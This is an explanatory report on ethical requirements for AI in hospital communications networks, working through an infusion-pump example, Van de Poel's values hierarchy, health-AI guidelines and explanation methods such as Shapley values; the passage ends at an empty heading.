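# Ethical requirements for AI in health-care communications networks: explainability, privacy, patient safety and cost

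## What does AI do in a health-care communications network?

A health-care communications network links computers, medical devices, home monitors and outside services, and carries patient data and device commands between them. For example, it carries a heart rate from a bedside to a nurses' desk, a prescription from a doctor's screen to a pump, and a blood result from a laboratory to a ward. Some AI systems on these networks look for attackers, some manage the traffic, and some analyze medical data to warn doctors and nurses about a patient.

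People who depend on these systems should be able to understand what they do. Patients' information should stay private, and nobody should come to avoidable harm, whether from an attack, a fault or the protective measure itself. Meeting these ethical requirements costs money, and a hospital deciding how much to spend on security usually compares the price with the losses it expects to suffer itself. It may therefore give little weight to injuries to patients or problems at a neighbouring hospital.

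### From the bedside to the cloud

Connected medical devices, such as bedside monitors, infusion pumps and some implants, send or receive data over a network. Claroty's *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?*, an investigation by a company that sells security for such devices, describes two data streams from one model of patient monitor. One goes to a central station, where staff can follow patients from a distance. The other goes to a server that shares heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen readings with other hospital systems. The server uses HL7 (Health Level Seven), a family of standards for formatting medical messages so that machines from different makers can read them.

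From there the reading can pass into the electronic patient record. *Closing the Loop*, a technical report on vital-sign monitoring, describes some monitors that take a shorter route, sending readings to the record by Bluetooth, Wi-Fi or mobile network, either directly or through a cloud service.

In the last stage, data leave the hospital. *Impact of virtual ICU implementation on clinical outcomes* (Nguyen, Hazard and Bonavia, 2026) describes this stage at a large academic medical centre in Hershey, Pennsylvania. Data from the monitors and the patient record flow to an outside cloud service, which calculates risk scores and displays them on a dashboard that a remote team of nurses watches. Besides the oxygen reading, the data include laboratory results, medication orders, radiology reports and insurance details.

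Engineers often divide these networks into four layers, which *Internet of Medical Things Systems Review* names sensor, gateway, cloud and visualization. The gateway collects data from the devices, sometimes cleans it, and passes it on. It matters here because it is a convenient place to monitor traffic.

Commands and settings travel in the opposite direction. The clearest example is the infusion pump, which delivers fluids and drugs into a patient's body at a controlled rate. *Securing Wireless Infusion Pumps in Healthcare Delivery Organizations* (O'Brien, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes how these pumps connect. A pump server sends each pump its software updates and its drug library, a file of medications, doses and flow rates used as a safety check. Some pumps also receive prescriptions automatically and record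 the treatment in the patient's record. The manufacturer can log in remotely for repairs and maintenance.

The guide's design puts the pumps in a closed-off zone of the network. They communicate with their server, which handles every outside connection, and a firewall blocks the pumps from the internet. Pumps need this protection because they are hard to secure. A pump may run an old operating system, it stays in service for years, and it may not accept antivirus software because regulators approve it in a fixed configuration. An intruder who takes over a pump could also use it to reach the rest of the hospital. O'Brien and colleagues built their version in a laboratory and acknowledge that a real hospital network is more complex.

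### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security has three traditional aims. Confidentiality means that only people with permission see the data. Integrity means that nothing alters the data wrongly. Availability means that people can reach the data when they need them. *Cyber Risk in Health Facilities* (Sardi, Rizzi and colleagues, 2020) defines cyber risk as an operational risk to information or technology that has consequences for any of these aims.

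Confidentiality can fail without any attacker. ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026) reports that a US health-care organisation blocked access to an AI decision-support tool after a physician entered information from more than 100 patient records into it. The physician may well have been trying to help those patients, but the patients still lost control over who held their medical details, and nobody can reliably undo a disclosure.

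A loss of data integrity can harm patients by leading someone to make a wrong decision. For example, if a monitor shows a normal oxygen level while the real one is falling, staff may not know to respond. *DSTAN-Med* (2026) describes an AI system for detecting falsified readings and tests it by inserting false data into continuous recordings from intensive-care monitors. The system detected 72.5% of the falsifications, about eight percentage points more than the best rival method reported in the paper, and 86.8% of its alarms were correct.

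For availability the example is a death. According to ICT&health's *What did the NHS learn after a cyberattack killed a patient?*, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust in London confirmed in 2025 that a cyberattack had delayed a patient's blood test result, and that the delay had partly contributed to the death. It was the first officially acknowledged British case linking a patient's death to ransomware, software that locks up an organisation's data or systems until it pays. (The wider evidence on attacks and patient harm comes later.)

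At a patient's bedside, making sure data arrives can matter more than keeping it confidential, which tends to get most of the attention in an ordinary office. A missing oxygen reading may be an emergency, which is more serious than the embarrassment of a leaked one.

### Three jobs for AI

Security AI looks for attacks or faults in the network and may act on what it finds. It is usually an intrusion detection system, which *Deep Learning for Cyber Threat Detection and Mitigation in Healthcare-IoT* (2026) divides into a source of information, an analysis and a response. The response can be passive, such as sending a notification, or active, such as disabling a device's communication.

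Jaiswal, Andersen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Device Interpretable Tsetlin Machine-Based Intrusion Detection for Secure IoMT*, tested a system of this kind whose rules a person can read. Their method, the Tsetlin machine, turns the measurements of a network connection into yes-or-no features and learns rules, called clauses, that join several features with "and" and "not". In an invented example, a rule matches if the connection is long, and far more data go out than come in, and the connection is not to the pump server. Each matching rule counts as a vote for or against a label such as "normal" or "data theft". The score for a label is the sum of w × C over all its rules, where C is 1 if the rule matches and 0 if it does not, and w is +1 or −1. The system chooses the label with the highest score, and an engineer can look up which rules voted for it.

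The system sorted traffic into normal activity and four stages of attack: scouting the network, breaking in, spreading to other machines and sending data out. It reached an F1 score of 97.83%, averaged equally across the five categories. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (the share of attacks the system catches). The trained model ran on a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card, so a hospital would not need to send its traffic elsewhere for analysis.

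It is doubtful how well that score would carry over to a hospital ward. The traffic came from a laboratory set-up of sensors and small computers, and only 12,348 of its 554,534 samples, about 2%, were normal. In a working hospital, the proportions are roughly reversed. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of normal connections and the hospital made a million of them a day, staff would face 10,000 false alarms daily, even if the detector had a high F1 score in the laboratory.

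Other designs put the detector at the gateway. *ML-FSID-FIS* works there from traffic patterns without opening the messages, so it needs no decryption and avoids reading patient data. ARPA-H's *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats* announces work that is further from use. ARPA-H, a US government agency for health research, is funding teams to build tools that find and repair weaknesses in hospital devices, in one case with machine learning that proposes and checks several possible fixes. Systems that actively respond to attacks have been in hospitals for years. ITPro's *Darktrace AI’s Antigena helps stop ransomware attack at Dordogne GHT* reports that a French hospital group installed such a system across its 11 hospitals in 2021, and that it later contained a Ryuk ransomware attack.

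Network-management AI decides how to route traffic and which traffic goes first. In the laboratory network that O'Brien and colleagues built, people made comparable decisions in advance when they divided the network into zones, wrote the firewall rules and set up the wireless controller. AI would adjust such settings while the network is running. If a wireless access point is overloaded, it might hold back visitors' video so that monitor alarms get through. A wrong priority can delay an alarm just as an attack can, but there would be no intruder for security AI to find.

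Clinical AI informs a patient's diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. The Hershey system, for example, scores patients for the risk of respiratory failure or unstable circulation. Experienced nurses cover about 187 beds and contact the bedside team when a score or the clinical picture worries them. Nguyen and colleagues compared 266 patients from October 2022 to April 2023 with 264 from the same months a year later. The average stay in intensive care fell from 232 to 198 hours, and time on a ventilator from 110 to 90 hours. Deaths in hospital fell from 33% to 25%, a difference that chance could explain.

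These results are encouraging but hard to attribute to the AI. The study covers one medical centre, had no concurrent control group, and tested the software and the remote nurses together. The paper also calls the earlier period both "initial implementation" and "pre-implementation", so it is unclear whether the study compared care with and without the system or the system's early and later use. It presents the findings as evidence of feasibility and possible efficiency gains, which seems right.

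Clinical AI also depends on the other two jobs being done well. *Medicine in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that an attacker who alters, deletes, adds or blocks a medical AI system's input data can make its output unreliable without tampering with the AI itself. A risk score calculated from a false oxygen reading looks the same on the dashboard as one calculated from a correct reading.

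### A pump that calls an unknown address

The rest of this report uses the following example. At night, an infusion pump that is treating a patient begins sending data to an address that nobody at the hospital recognises. Security AI detects this and can alert staff and leave the pump alone, restrict the pump's traffic (for instance, by letting it connect only to its own server), or cut the pump off from the network. The second and third options are automated responses, which are actions that security AI takes without waiting for a person.

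O'Brien and colleagues name three threats to a connected pump: someone may read the patient's information, change the prescribed dose or interfere with how the pump works. An alert doesn't address any of these until someone reads it, which may take a while at night. Disconnecting the pump from the network stops the outgoing data, but it also stops drug-library updates, automatic prescriptions and the flow of treatment data to the record. Whether the infusion continues safely depends on the pump model and how the ward uses it. Restricting the pump's connections seems the obvious compromise, provided someone has worked out beforehand which ones it needs.

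Something similar happened with bedside monitors. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, warned in *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) that certain monitors began collecting patient data and sending it outside once connected to the internet. An outsider might also take control of a monitor or crash it. *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, traced the problem to a fixed outside address in the monitor's software and classed it as a hidden function.

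Claroty disagreed that the address was "hidden", because it appeared in the manual with instructions for hospitals to assign it to their own central station. The maker had chosen an address that belongs to the public internet instead of one reserved for private networks. If a hospital didn't follow the instructions, the monitor would try to connect to its central station over the internet. This account of how the fault arose is more convincing because anyone can check the manual, but it doesn't establish what anybody intended. The immediate advice changed little, since Claroty also urged hospitals to block the address.

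Similarly, a thief, malware or a poorly chosen factory setting can all cause the same odd connection from the pump at night, and the traffic alone may not show which one is responsible.

In July 2025 the maker released a software patch for the monitors that removed their networking entirely, so staff could see a patient's vital signs only by standing next to the device. The FDA knew of no injuries from the original fault. It advised unplugging the monitor and finding another if a patient's care relied on remote monitoring.

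### An ethical aim in one sentence

In *Advancing the cybersecurity of the healthcare system*, Radanliev and De Roure (2022) proposed self-adapting AI that could forecast cyber risk before a fault or breach occurs. It would be small enough to run on "edge" devices (the equipment at the outer end of a network, near the patient). They were planning for the next pandemic, which they call Disease X, and a second part of the plan applies the same AI to bottlenecks in vaccine supply.

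The forecasts would cover losses from primary and secondary failures. A primary failure is the health system's own failure when the event happens. Secondary failures follow elsewhere, such as delayed operations and late cancer diagnoses. Radanliev and De Roure observe that primary risk is easy to calculate, but that no mechanism exists for reporting secondary risk. This matters for any hospital budget because patients often bear the losses that are hardest to count.

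Their ethical aim, stated in one sentence, is for AI in the communications network and the security technology around it to develop ethically and in ways that humans can understand, while preserving as much user trust and privacy as possible. The rest of their discussion of ethics is about gender and racial bias.

The aim is reasonable but too vague to build from. "Humans" might mean the patient, the night nurse or the network engineer, who need to know different things about the pump. The sentence includes no measure of trust or privacy, and it omits patient safety, although the authors recognise elsewhere that compromised data and disrupted care can both lead to deaths. Self-adaptation makes the system even harder to explain, because an explanation that was accurate at installation may stop being accurate once the system has changed itself. The paper is also a conceptual design, with obstacles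 and milestones but no measured results. The aim still had to be turned into requirements, which the next section covers.

A fuller starting point is the four principles of medical ethics that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979. Respect for autonomy means letting people make informed decisions about their own lives and care. Non-maleficence means not causing harm. Beneficence means acting for the patient's good and weighing benefits against risks. Justice means sharing benefits, burdens and risks fairly.

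All four principles apply to the pump. Autonomy is at issue because the patient never agreed to send data to a stranger and probably does not know that software watches the pump's traffic. Non-maleficence applies both to leaving the connection open and to closing it, since either may do harm. Beneficence is a reason to keep the pump on the network, because the network keeps the pump's drug library up to date. Justice is relevant because the same alert may reach a staffed security desk at one hospital and an empty office at another. One of the projects ARPA-H is funding, led by Siemens Healthineers, is meant especially for hospitals without a staffed security desk.

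## How does an ethical principle become a design requirement?

Before an engineer can test whether a hospital network preserves as much trust and privacy as possible, someone has to turn that aim into statements that a system either meets or fails. Ibo van de Poel, a professor of ethics and technology at Delft, calls his method for doing this the values hierarchy.

### From values to requirements

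*Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) describes a three-level hierarchy. Values, such as privacy or safety, are at the top and describe what is good in general terms. Norms, in the middle, spell out what respecting a value means in a particular setting. Design requirements, at the bottom, are specific enough to build and test.

In a lecture reported in the Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), Van de Poel applied his hierarchy of values, norms and requirements to a henhouse. The value is animal welfare, and one norm is that a hen should have enough living space. The requirements include at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65% of the area. An inspector can check these with a tape measure. But 450 square centimetres is smaller than a sheet of A4 paper, so a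 requirement can be testable and still do little for the value it is meant to serve. Someone in the audience asked whether a designer who cares about animal welfare should be designing battery cages at all. Van de Poel replied that the question matters morally but his method doesn't cover it.

Before designers can turn a value into norms, they have to decide what the value means. Van de Poel shows how three conceptions of privacy would each change a health app. If privacy is secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If privacy is control, the app needs a screen where users choose who receives which data, and a database that records their choices. The third conception is contextual integrity, which means that information should go only where the norms of its setting allow. Most people expect their doctor, but not their employer, to have their medical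 data. Designers who take this view must establish those norms beforehand and build them into the app.

A designer can check a hierarchy in two directions. Going down, the designer asks whether meeting the requirements counts as respecting the value. Van de Poel's lecture slides, also titled *Design for values*, include this test, which the henhouse arguably fails. Going up, the designer picks an existing feature and asks what it is for. The firewall around O'Brien and colleagues' pumps, for instance, makes it harder for an outsider to change a dose, which serves patient safety. If a security product keeps a copy of every message for seven years and nobody can explain why, the hospital should probably delete the copies. The upward check is especially useful to a hospital that buys its security AI ready-made, because the supplier may never have written down the values behind it.

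### Three requirements for the pump

The hierarchy for the pump that contacts an unknown address might look like this. The figures are invented, and a real hospital would have to set its own.

| Value | Norm | Design requirement | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | The nurse on duty can tell what has happened and what to do | The alert gives the pump and bed, what the AI noticed, what it has done and what the nurse should do | In a simulation, at least 18 of 20 nurses new to the system correctly answer four questions about the alert within a minute |
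| Privacy | Details of a patient's treatment reach only the people treating that patient | The AI reads the addresses, times and sizes of messages but not their contents | Testers send 1,000 made-up patient records across the network, and no name, patient number or prescription from them appears in the AI's files or outgoing messages |
| Patient safety | The AI's response does not interrupt treatment | The AI blocks the unknown address but leaves the infusion and the link to the pump server running | In 200 trials covering every pump model in use, the block takes effect within 10 seconds, the link stays up and the infusion stays within 5% of its set rate |

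To turn understandability into a requirement, designers mainly have to decide who must understand the system. Van de Poel lists several things that explainability can mean, including why an algorithm produced an output, how it learned something, and what reasons support a decision. A night nurse mostly needs the reasons for a decision, so this norm leaves out the algorithm's inner workings, although the engineer who investigates in the morning will want to know about them. The requirement also assumes that four pieces of information are enough. The pass condition measures what nurses understood, which is harder to test than whether they liked the alert but closer to the value of understandability. Even if 18 out of 20 nurses pass, the sample is so small that the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 70%.

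The privacy norm relies on contextual integrity. Defining privacy as strict secrecy might forbid the AI to watch the pump at all, and defining it as control would mean asking permission from a patient who may be asleep or sedated. Someone also had to decide that the security company is not one of the people treating the patient. The requirement depends on addresses, times and sizes being harmless enough to read, which is disputable, as a later section explains.

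The privacy requirement also conflicts with the understandability requirement. The nurse's alert must identify the bed, but the AI cannot determine which bed it is from message addresses and sizes. One solution is for the AI to identify only the pump and for a separate system inside the hospital to look up the bed.

For safety, the most important judgement is that the norm covers harm from the AI's own response. If the requirement covered only the speed of a block, a system could pass by disconnecting everything. Designers must also decide how many trials are enough, which depends on an ethical choice about how rare failures must be. A system that passes n trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 200 trials that is 1.5%, and showing that failures occur less than once in a thousand times would take about 3,000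 trials without a failure.

These tests may also go out of date, because a detector that keeps learning after installation could pass all three and then fail one months later. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, point out that people may not understand how a machine-learning system learns certain things, so its designers also need to pay attention to transparency and accountability. Van de Poel recommends monitoring systems in use, which for the pump would mean repeating the tests after every significant update.

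### Why no design can have the most of everything

The conflict over the bed number is one case of a wider problem. Loi, Christen and colleagues (2019), in *Cybersecurity in health*, reviewed 75 papers and argue that cybersecurity is a means to four aims of health IT. They connect each aim to the four principles of medical ethics:

- Quality and efficiency mostly serve beneficence, because better or cheaper services can help more people.
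- Privacy serves autonomy. It also serves non-maleficence, since leaked health information can lead to discrimination or blackmail.
- Usability mostly serves justice, because a system that only confident computer users can operate leaves out people who are often disadvantaged already. It also affects autonomy and non-maleficence.
- Safety mostly serves non-maleficence.

They argue that cybersecurity cannot advance all four aims at once. Medical implants are the most concrete example. Encryption and identity checks protect the patient from attackers, but they also slow the implant's response and use up its battery. When the battery runs out, the patient needs surgery to replace the device, so these protections lead to an earlier operation, which has its own risks.

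Loi and colleagues also work through five imaginary designs, each of which pushes some aims to the limit. One design maximises privacy and safety by collecting and sharing as little data as possible and keeping devices off the network, so eavesdroppers have little to intercept and attackers have few ways in. However, the hospital gives up services that depend on data, which reduces beneficence. The design protects patients' control over their information, which is one part of their autonomy, but patients with implants lose wireless monitoring and are less free to live away from medical care. The patch that removed the Contec monitors' networking came close to this design.

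Another design puts justice first by giving everyone an electronic health record with a simple login and the same single privacy setting. Elderly patients and those who struggle to read may find it easier to use, and so gain some autonomy. People also have less reason to get around the security, for example by writing a complicated password on a sticky note. But patients cannot choose who sees which parts of their record, and the weak login puts the most vulnerable patients' privacy at risk.

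Loi and colleagues acknowledge that these cases are extreme and that real designers try to accommodate every principle to some degree. The cases show that no system can maximize every principle at once, but not that a particular hospital must already give up some safety to gain more privacy. Blocking the pump's unknown address, for instance, could improve both.

### Handling a conflict between values

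Van de Poel describes four ways to deal with conflicting values. His slides apply them to NarxCare, software that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. A patient named Kathryn could not get opioids because of a high score, which probably came from medicines for her pets. A more explainable system might have helped avoid the mistake, but more explanation can also intrude on people's privacy.

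One approach is to calculate the best option. The slides give privacy a weight of 3 and explainability a weight of 2, and score three designs on each:

| Design | Privacy score | Explainability score | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 3 × 5 + 2 × 1 = 17 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 × 3 + 2 × 3 = 15 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 3 × 2 + 2 × 5 = 16 |

Design A wins, but C would win if the two values had equal weight. Van de Poel warns that the result depends on arbitrary choices such as the measurement scale, and that some values may have no common measure.

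Satisficing means setting a minimum for each value and accepting any design that meets all of them. If both scores must be at least 3, only design B passes, although it came last in the calculation. The difficulty is deciding where to set the minimums, though the law may supply some of them. The method may also accept several designs, or none.

In respecification, designers reconsider what the conflicting values mean. If privacy means collecting no personal information, it may conflict with explaining a score. If it means collecting information only with consent, the conflict may disappear. But designers risk removing a conflict by weakening one of the values, for instance by relying on a consent form that nobody reads.

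The remaining approach, innovation, is to find a new design that avoids the conflict, as the separate bed look-up does for the pump, but sometimes no such design exists.

It makes sense to start with minimum requirements for the pump, because better privacy does not make up for an interrupted infusion. The hospital can then use weighted scores to choose among the designs that pass, or look for a new design if none do.

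People can also disagree about whether a value is relevant, how much it matters, what it means or how to specify it. Van de Poel suggested in his Delft lecture that the hierarchy can show where such disagreements lie. A nurse and a security engineer may agree about patient safety and differ only over whether 10 seconds is fast enough. They may also agree on a requirement for different reasons, which is enough to build the system. A weakness of negotiation is that the result may reflect the views of whoever has the most power, and the patient attached to the pump is unlikely to take part.

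### What the WHO and FUTURE-AI ask for

Health organisations and researchers have published guidance that helps turn ethical principles into design requirements. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), a review for people who carry out ultrasound scans, summarises two of the main examples. In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) set out six principles for health AI. Among them are human autonomy, safety, accountability and equity, and the WHO also wants AI to be transparent and explainable. In 2024 the WHO added more than forty recommendations on large multi-modal models, which work with several kinds of data, such as text and images. It warned that these models can encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

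FUTURE-AI is a guideline from 117 experts in 50 countries, published in the medical journal *BMJ* in 2025. It has six principles: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. Thirty recommended practices put them into effect. For example, users should log the AI's predictions and the clinical decisions that follow, and audit the system periodically in case its performance drifts. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations on AI in radiology, counts 28 items and gives the first one under universality as defining the intended use and what users require. This item draws attention to differences between hospitals in their patients, equipment and IT.

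In the hierarchy, the WHO's principles are values, while most of these FUTURE-AI practices are norms. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* (2026) describes FUTURE-AI as a set of broad principles. A hospital still has to write the requirements. For example, FUTURE-AI recommends calibrated uncertainty, which means that stated probabilities should match what happens. If a detector gives each of 100 alerts an 80% chance of being a real attack, about 80 of them should be real. An engineer can test that once someone decides how large an error is acceptable. Similarly, an instruction to keep logs doesn't specify what to record, for how long or who may read it, and a detailed log of the pump's traffic may create a privacy problem.

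### Are principles enough?

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) doubts that lists of principles will change much. At least 84 initiatives had published such lists by then, many with principles similar to those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argues that principles work in medicine because of conditions that AI development lacks.

Doctors and patients share the basic aim of improving the patient's health, and doctors have a duty to act in the patient's interest, whereas a private company's main duty is to its shareholders. Medicine also has a long history of learning from its failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, for example, followed the Nazi experiments on human beings. AI developers come from many fields and have no comparable shared account of what a good developer does. Medicine has ethics committees, professional boards and other institutions that turn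 principles into everyday practice. Doctors can also lose their licence to practise, while in most countries a software engineer expelled from a professional body can carry on working.

Agreement on a principle doesn't justify the norms and requirements that people derive from it, as Mittelstadt points out, so each step in the values hierarchy needs its own defence. People who agree that the pump should be safe may still reasonably object to the 5% margin. Vague words such as "fairness" can hide these disagreements until somebody tries to build something.

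Evidence on professional codes supports these doubts. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis that found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes affected behaviour only when organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

The contrast between medicine and AI is less sharp in hospitals, where nurses and doctors have professional duties to the patient and a regulator oversees the pump. Mittelstadt was also writing before the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. But a nurse's duties do not bind the company that wrote the security AI, and the nurse can hardly answer for a rule that nobody on the ward has seen. Mittelstadt's worry therefore still applies to the security AI, the part of the network that patients and clinicians know least about.

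Spiekermann (2021), in *From Value-lists to Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000TM*, replies directly to Mittelstadt. IEEE 7000, which Spiekermann helped develop, is a standard process for dealing with ethical concerns during system design. In this process, a project team and a wide group of stakeholders ask which values the system would help or harm, how it would affect people's character over time, and which personal principles they want to preserve. They group the answers. Managers and stakeholder representatives then rank the groups, and the team checks the ranking against the law and other outside commitments. The team translates the values into "ethical value requirements", some technical and some organisational, and then translates these into system requirements. If the likely harm outweighs the good, the team should consider not building the system.

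Spiekermann also argues that starting from a ready-made list of values can mislead a team. Students considered a system for tracking elderly customers' locations in a clothes shop. A group given a list of values picked privacy as the main ethical issue. Another group, which had no list, visited the shop, talked to customers and concluded that the customers most wanted help. Privacy would still rank above help after the legal check, but the second group had learned what the system was for. A hospital could do the same by talking to night nurses before it designs an alert.

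There is less evidence that the process changes finished products. In a case study of a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, students identified 54 ways the platform might violate values and 63 positive values it might promote. The chief executive was not enthusiastic about facing the problems or paying to avoid them, and Spiekermann does not report that the platform changed as a result. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) concludes that different ethical theories encourage different perspectives on a technology, and recommends using several. This is evidence that structured questions help people notice more, which is useful, but it does not show that the resulting designs are safer.

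Spiekermann acknowledges that nobody can measure ethical success precisely. That is true of a value such as compassion, but someone could have run a rougher test by counting how many of the 54 problems remained in the platform a year later. The standard provides the method that Mittelstadt said was missing, but it doesn't ensure accountability, because an unwilling chief executive can ignore the results.

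A safety assurance case can come closer to providing accountability. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the pump, one claim would be that blocking an address does not interrupt treatment. The 200 trials would be the evidence, and the case would state the assumption that the hospital uses only the models it tested. A reviewer can challenge any of these. The FDA's 2014 guidance on infusion pumps recommends that manufacturers submit an assurance case when they seek permission to sell a pump, so a regulator can question the argument before the pump reaches a patient.

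An assurance case can still become a formality. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had missed key dangers, partly because they assumed from the start that it was safe. An assurance case for the pump would need a sceptical reader with the power to reject it.

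## Who must understand the AI, and what must they be told?

A night nurse and a sceptical reader of an assurance case both need to understand the AI that monitors a pump, but they need different information. The reader may have weeks to study test results, while the nurse has perhaps a minute to read an alert.

### Transparency, interpretability and explanation

In *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2020), Amann, Blasimme and colleagues note that people often use "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms. The distinction matters because a hospital can have one without the others.

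Transparency is openness about how developers built and tested a system. *Advancing ethical AI in healthcare through interpretability* (Ning, Liu and Liu, 2025) treats transparency as broader than interpretability. Transparency includes where the training data came from, how the developers measured performance and which limitations they know about. Interpretability means that a person can follow how a model's inputs lead to its output. An explanation is information about why an AI gave a particular output, suited to what its recipient has to decide. A system is explainable if it can supply that information.

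Suppose a company publishes its detector's error rates and training data, but the detector contains millions of adjustable numbers that nobody can follow. The detector is transparent but not interpretable. If another company's detector uses twenty simple rules that the company keeps secret, it is interpretable but not transparent. A nurse working at night may not learn anything useful from either detector.

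Explanations can also cover a system in general or a single case. Amann and colleagues compare AI with a laboratory test. Doctors know the chemistry behind a blood test, but they can't say why one sample gave the result it did. AI tools can often explain both, by ranking the inputs that matter most overall and listing those that mattered for one prediction. A general explanation may be enough for low-risk uses. Riskier uses call for explanations of single cases, since an odd combination of inputs can reveal a false prediction. For the pump, a general explanation would help the hospital decide whether to buy the detector, but staff who receive an alarm need an explanation of that alarm.

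### Four people and their decisions

When the pump contacts an unknown address, at least four people may need to make a decision. One is the clinical engineer, who maintains the hospital's medical devices.

| Person | Decision | What the explanation must let them do |
|---|---|---|
| Security analyst | Is this an attack, a fault or normal activity, and does it affect other devices? | Compare the address, times and data volumes with the pump's usual traffic, and search for the same pattern elsewhere |
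| Clinical engineer | Can the pump stay in service, and which connections does it need? | Check the traffic against the pump's model, software version and recent maintenance, and predict what a block would interrupt |
| Nurse or doctor | Is the patient safe, and should treatment continue on this pump? | Find out whether the infusion is running correctly, which functions have stopped and whom to call |
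| Patient | Is there a reason to ask for another pump, or to complain afterwards? | Learn in ordinary words what happened, whether it affected treatment or personal data, and what part the AI played |

The nurse's explanation contains almost nothing about AI, because the nurse needs facts about the pump and the patient. The engineer may be able to determine fastest whether the unknown address is legitimate. It may be if the manufacturer moved its update server last week. The detector has no access to the manufacturer's announcements, so even a perfect explanation of its score would leave out the most important fact, which is whether the server moved.

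Patients usually get their explanation later, from a member of staff. In *"Just" accuracy?*, Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) argue that hospitals have an ethical duty to give patients explanations, because decisions that affect someone's health need a justification, whether or not the patient has any scientific interest in the model.

### How Shapley values explain an alarm

One common way to explain a single output is to calculate how much each feature, or input, contributed to it. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a method for dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members. Applied to AI, this method treats the features as the members and the output as the winnings. Ning and colleagues list SHAP, which uses this method and works with any type of model, among the most common tools for explaining clinical AI.

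The Shapley value of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and S is a set of features that does not include i. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the score when the model has only those features. The sum covers every possible S, including the empty set. The formula gives the average change in the score when feature i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

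In an invented example, the pump's detector uses two features: whether the address is new and whether the data volume is unusual.

| Features present | Alarm score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| New address only | 0.40 |
| Unusual volume only | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.90 |

If the address comes first, it raises the score by 0.30, from 0.10 to 0.40. If it comes second, it raises the score by 0.70, from 0.20 to 0.90. Its average contribution is 0.50. The volume adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, so its average contribution is 0.30. The two averages add up to 0.80, which is the difference between the starting score of 0.10 and the final score of 0.90.

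The analyst would want to know that half of the increase comes from the two features appearing together, which these numbers don't show. Separately, the features would add only 0.30 and 0.10, and the method splits the extra 0.40 equally between them. Another detector might give 0.10 for neither feature, 0.60 for the new address, 0.40 for the volume and 0.90 for both. Its Shapley values would also be 0.50 and 0.30. But if both detectors raise an alarm at 0.50, a new address alone would set off the second but not the first.

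Real detectors use many more features. With 40 features, there are more than a trillion sets to check, so software usually estimates the contributions. The software also needs a way to represent an absent feature. It often substitutes typical values from past traffic, and using different past traffic can change the contributions.

Ning and colleagues note that several models may be almost equally accurate but rely on different features. Researchers call such a group a Rashomon set. For example, one detector might attribute the pump's alarm mainly to the address and another mainly to the volume. A newer method, ShapleyVIC, measures how much a feature's overall importance varies across these models. Such differences are a reason not to treat one model's explanation as a fact about the attack.

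A nurse learns very little from "address 0.50, volume 0.30". The values don't show whether the infusion is running at the right rate, what the hospital has blocked or what to do next. They also don't establish what caused the traffic. The total of 0.90 means a 90% chance of an attack only if the detector's scores are calibrated. The values are more useful to the analyst because they suggest where to start looking.

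### Models that people can read

An alternative is to choose a model simple enough to need no separate calculation. Ning and colleagues give decision trees and scoring systems as examples and describe software that builds such systems from data. One program, RiskSLIM, selects a few predictors and gives each a whole number of points.

A scoring system for the pump might give three points for a new address, two for an unusual data volume and one for activity at night, and subtract four if the address is on the manufacturer's list. The system raises an alarm at five points, and a pump with all three warning signs scores six. The engineer can see immediately that if the address were on the manufacturer's list, the score would fall to two and there would be no alarm.

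The Tsetlin machine that Jaiswal and colleagues tested on medical-device traffic in 2026 is more complicated, but an analyst can still read the rules behind each label. A rule that requires both a new address and an unusual volume would show the combination that the Shapley values did not. An analyst who sees the label "data theft" knows to look for missing records as well as an intruder. However, reading one rule is easier than understanding how hundreds work together. The system's high F1 score doesn't mean analysts can use the rules to make better decisions.

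Researchers disagree about whether readable models are less accurate. Amann and colleagues report that traditional methods such as logistic regression often perform worse than neural networks. They also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that this trade-off results from poor modelling and that developers should use readable models from the start. Amann and colleagues accept that readable models generally provide more accurate explanations of how they work than after-the-fact approximations, but think approximations still have some value.

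For network traffic, Rudin's position seems the better starting point, because each measurement already means something on its own, such as an address or a number of bytes, whereas a single pixel in an X-ray means almost nothing. Before accepting an opaque detector, a hospital could reasonably ask the supplier to show that it catches more attacks than a readable one.

### Why require explanations?

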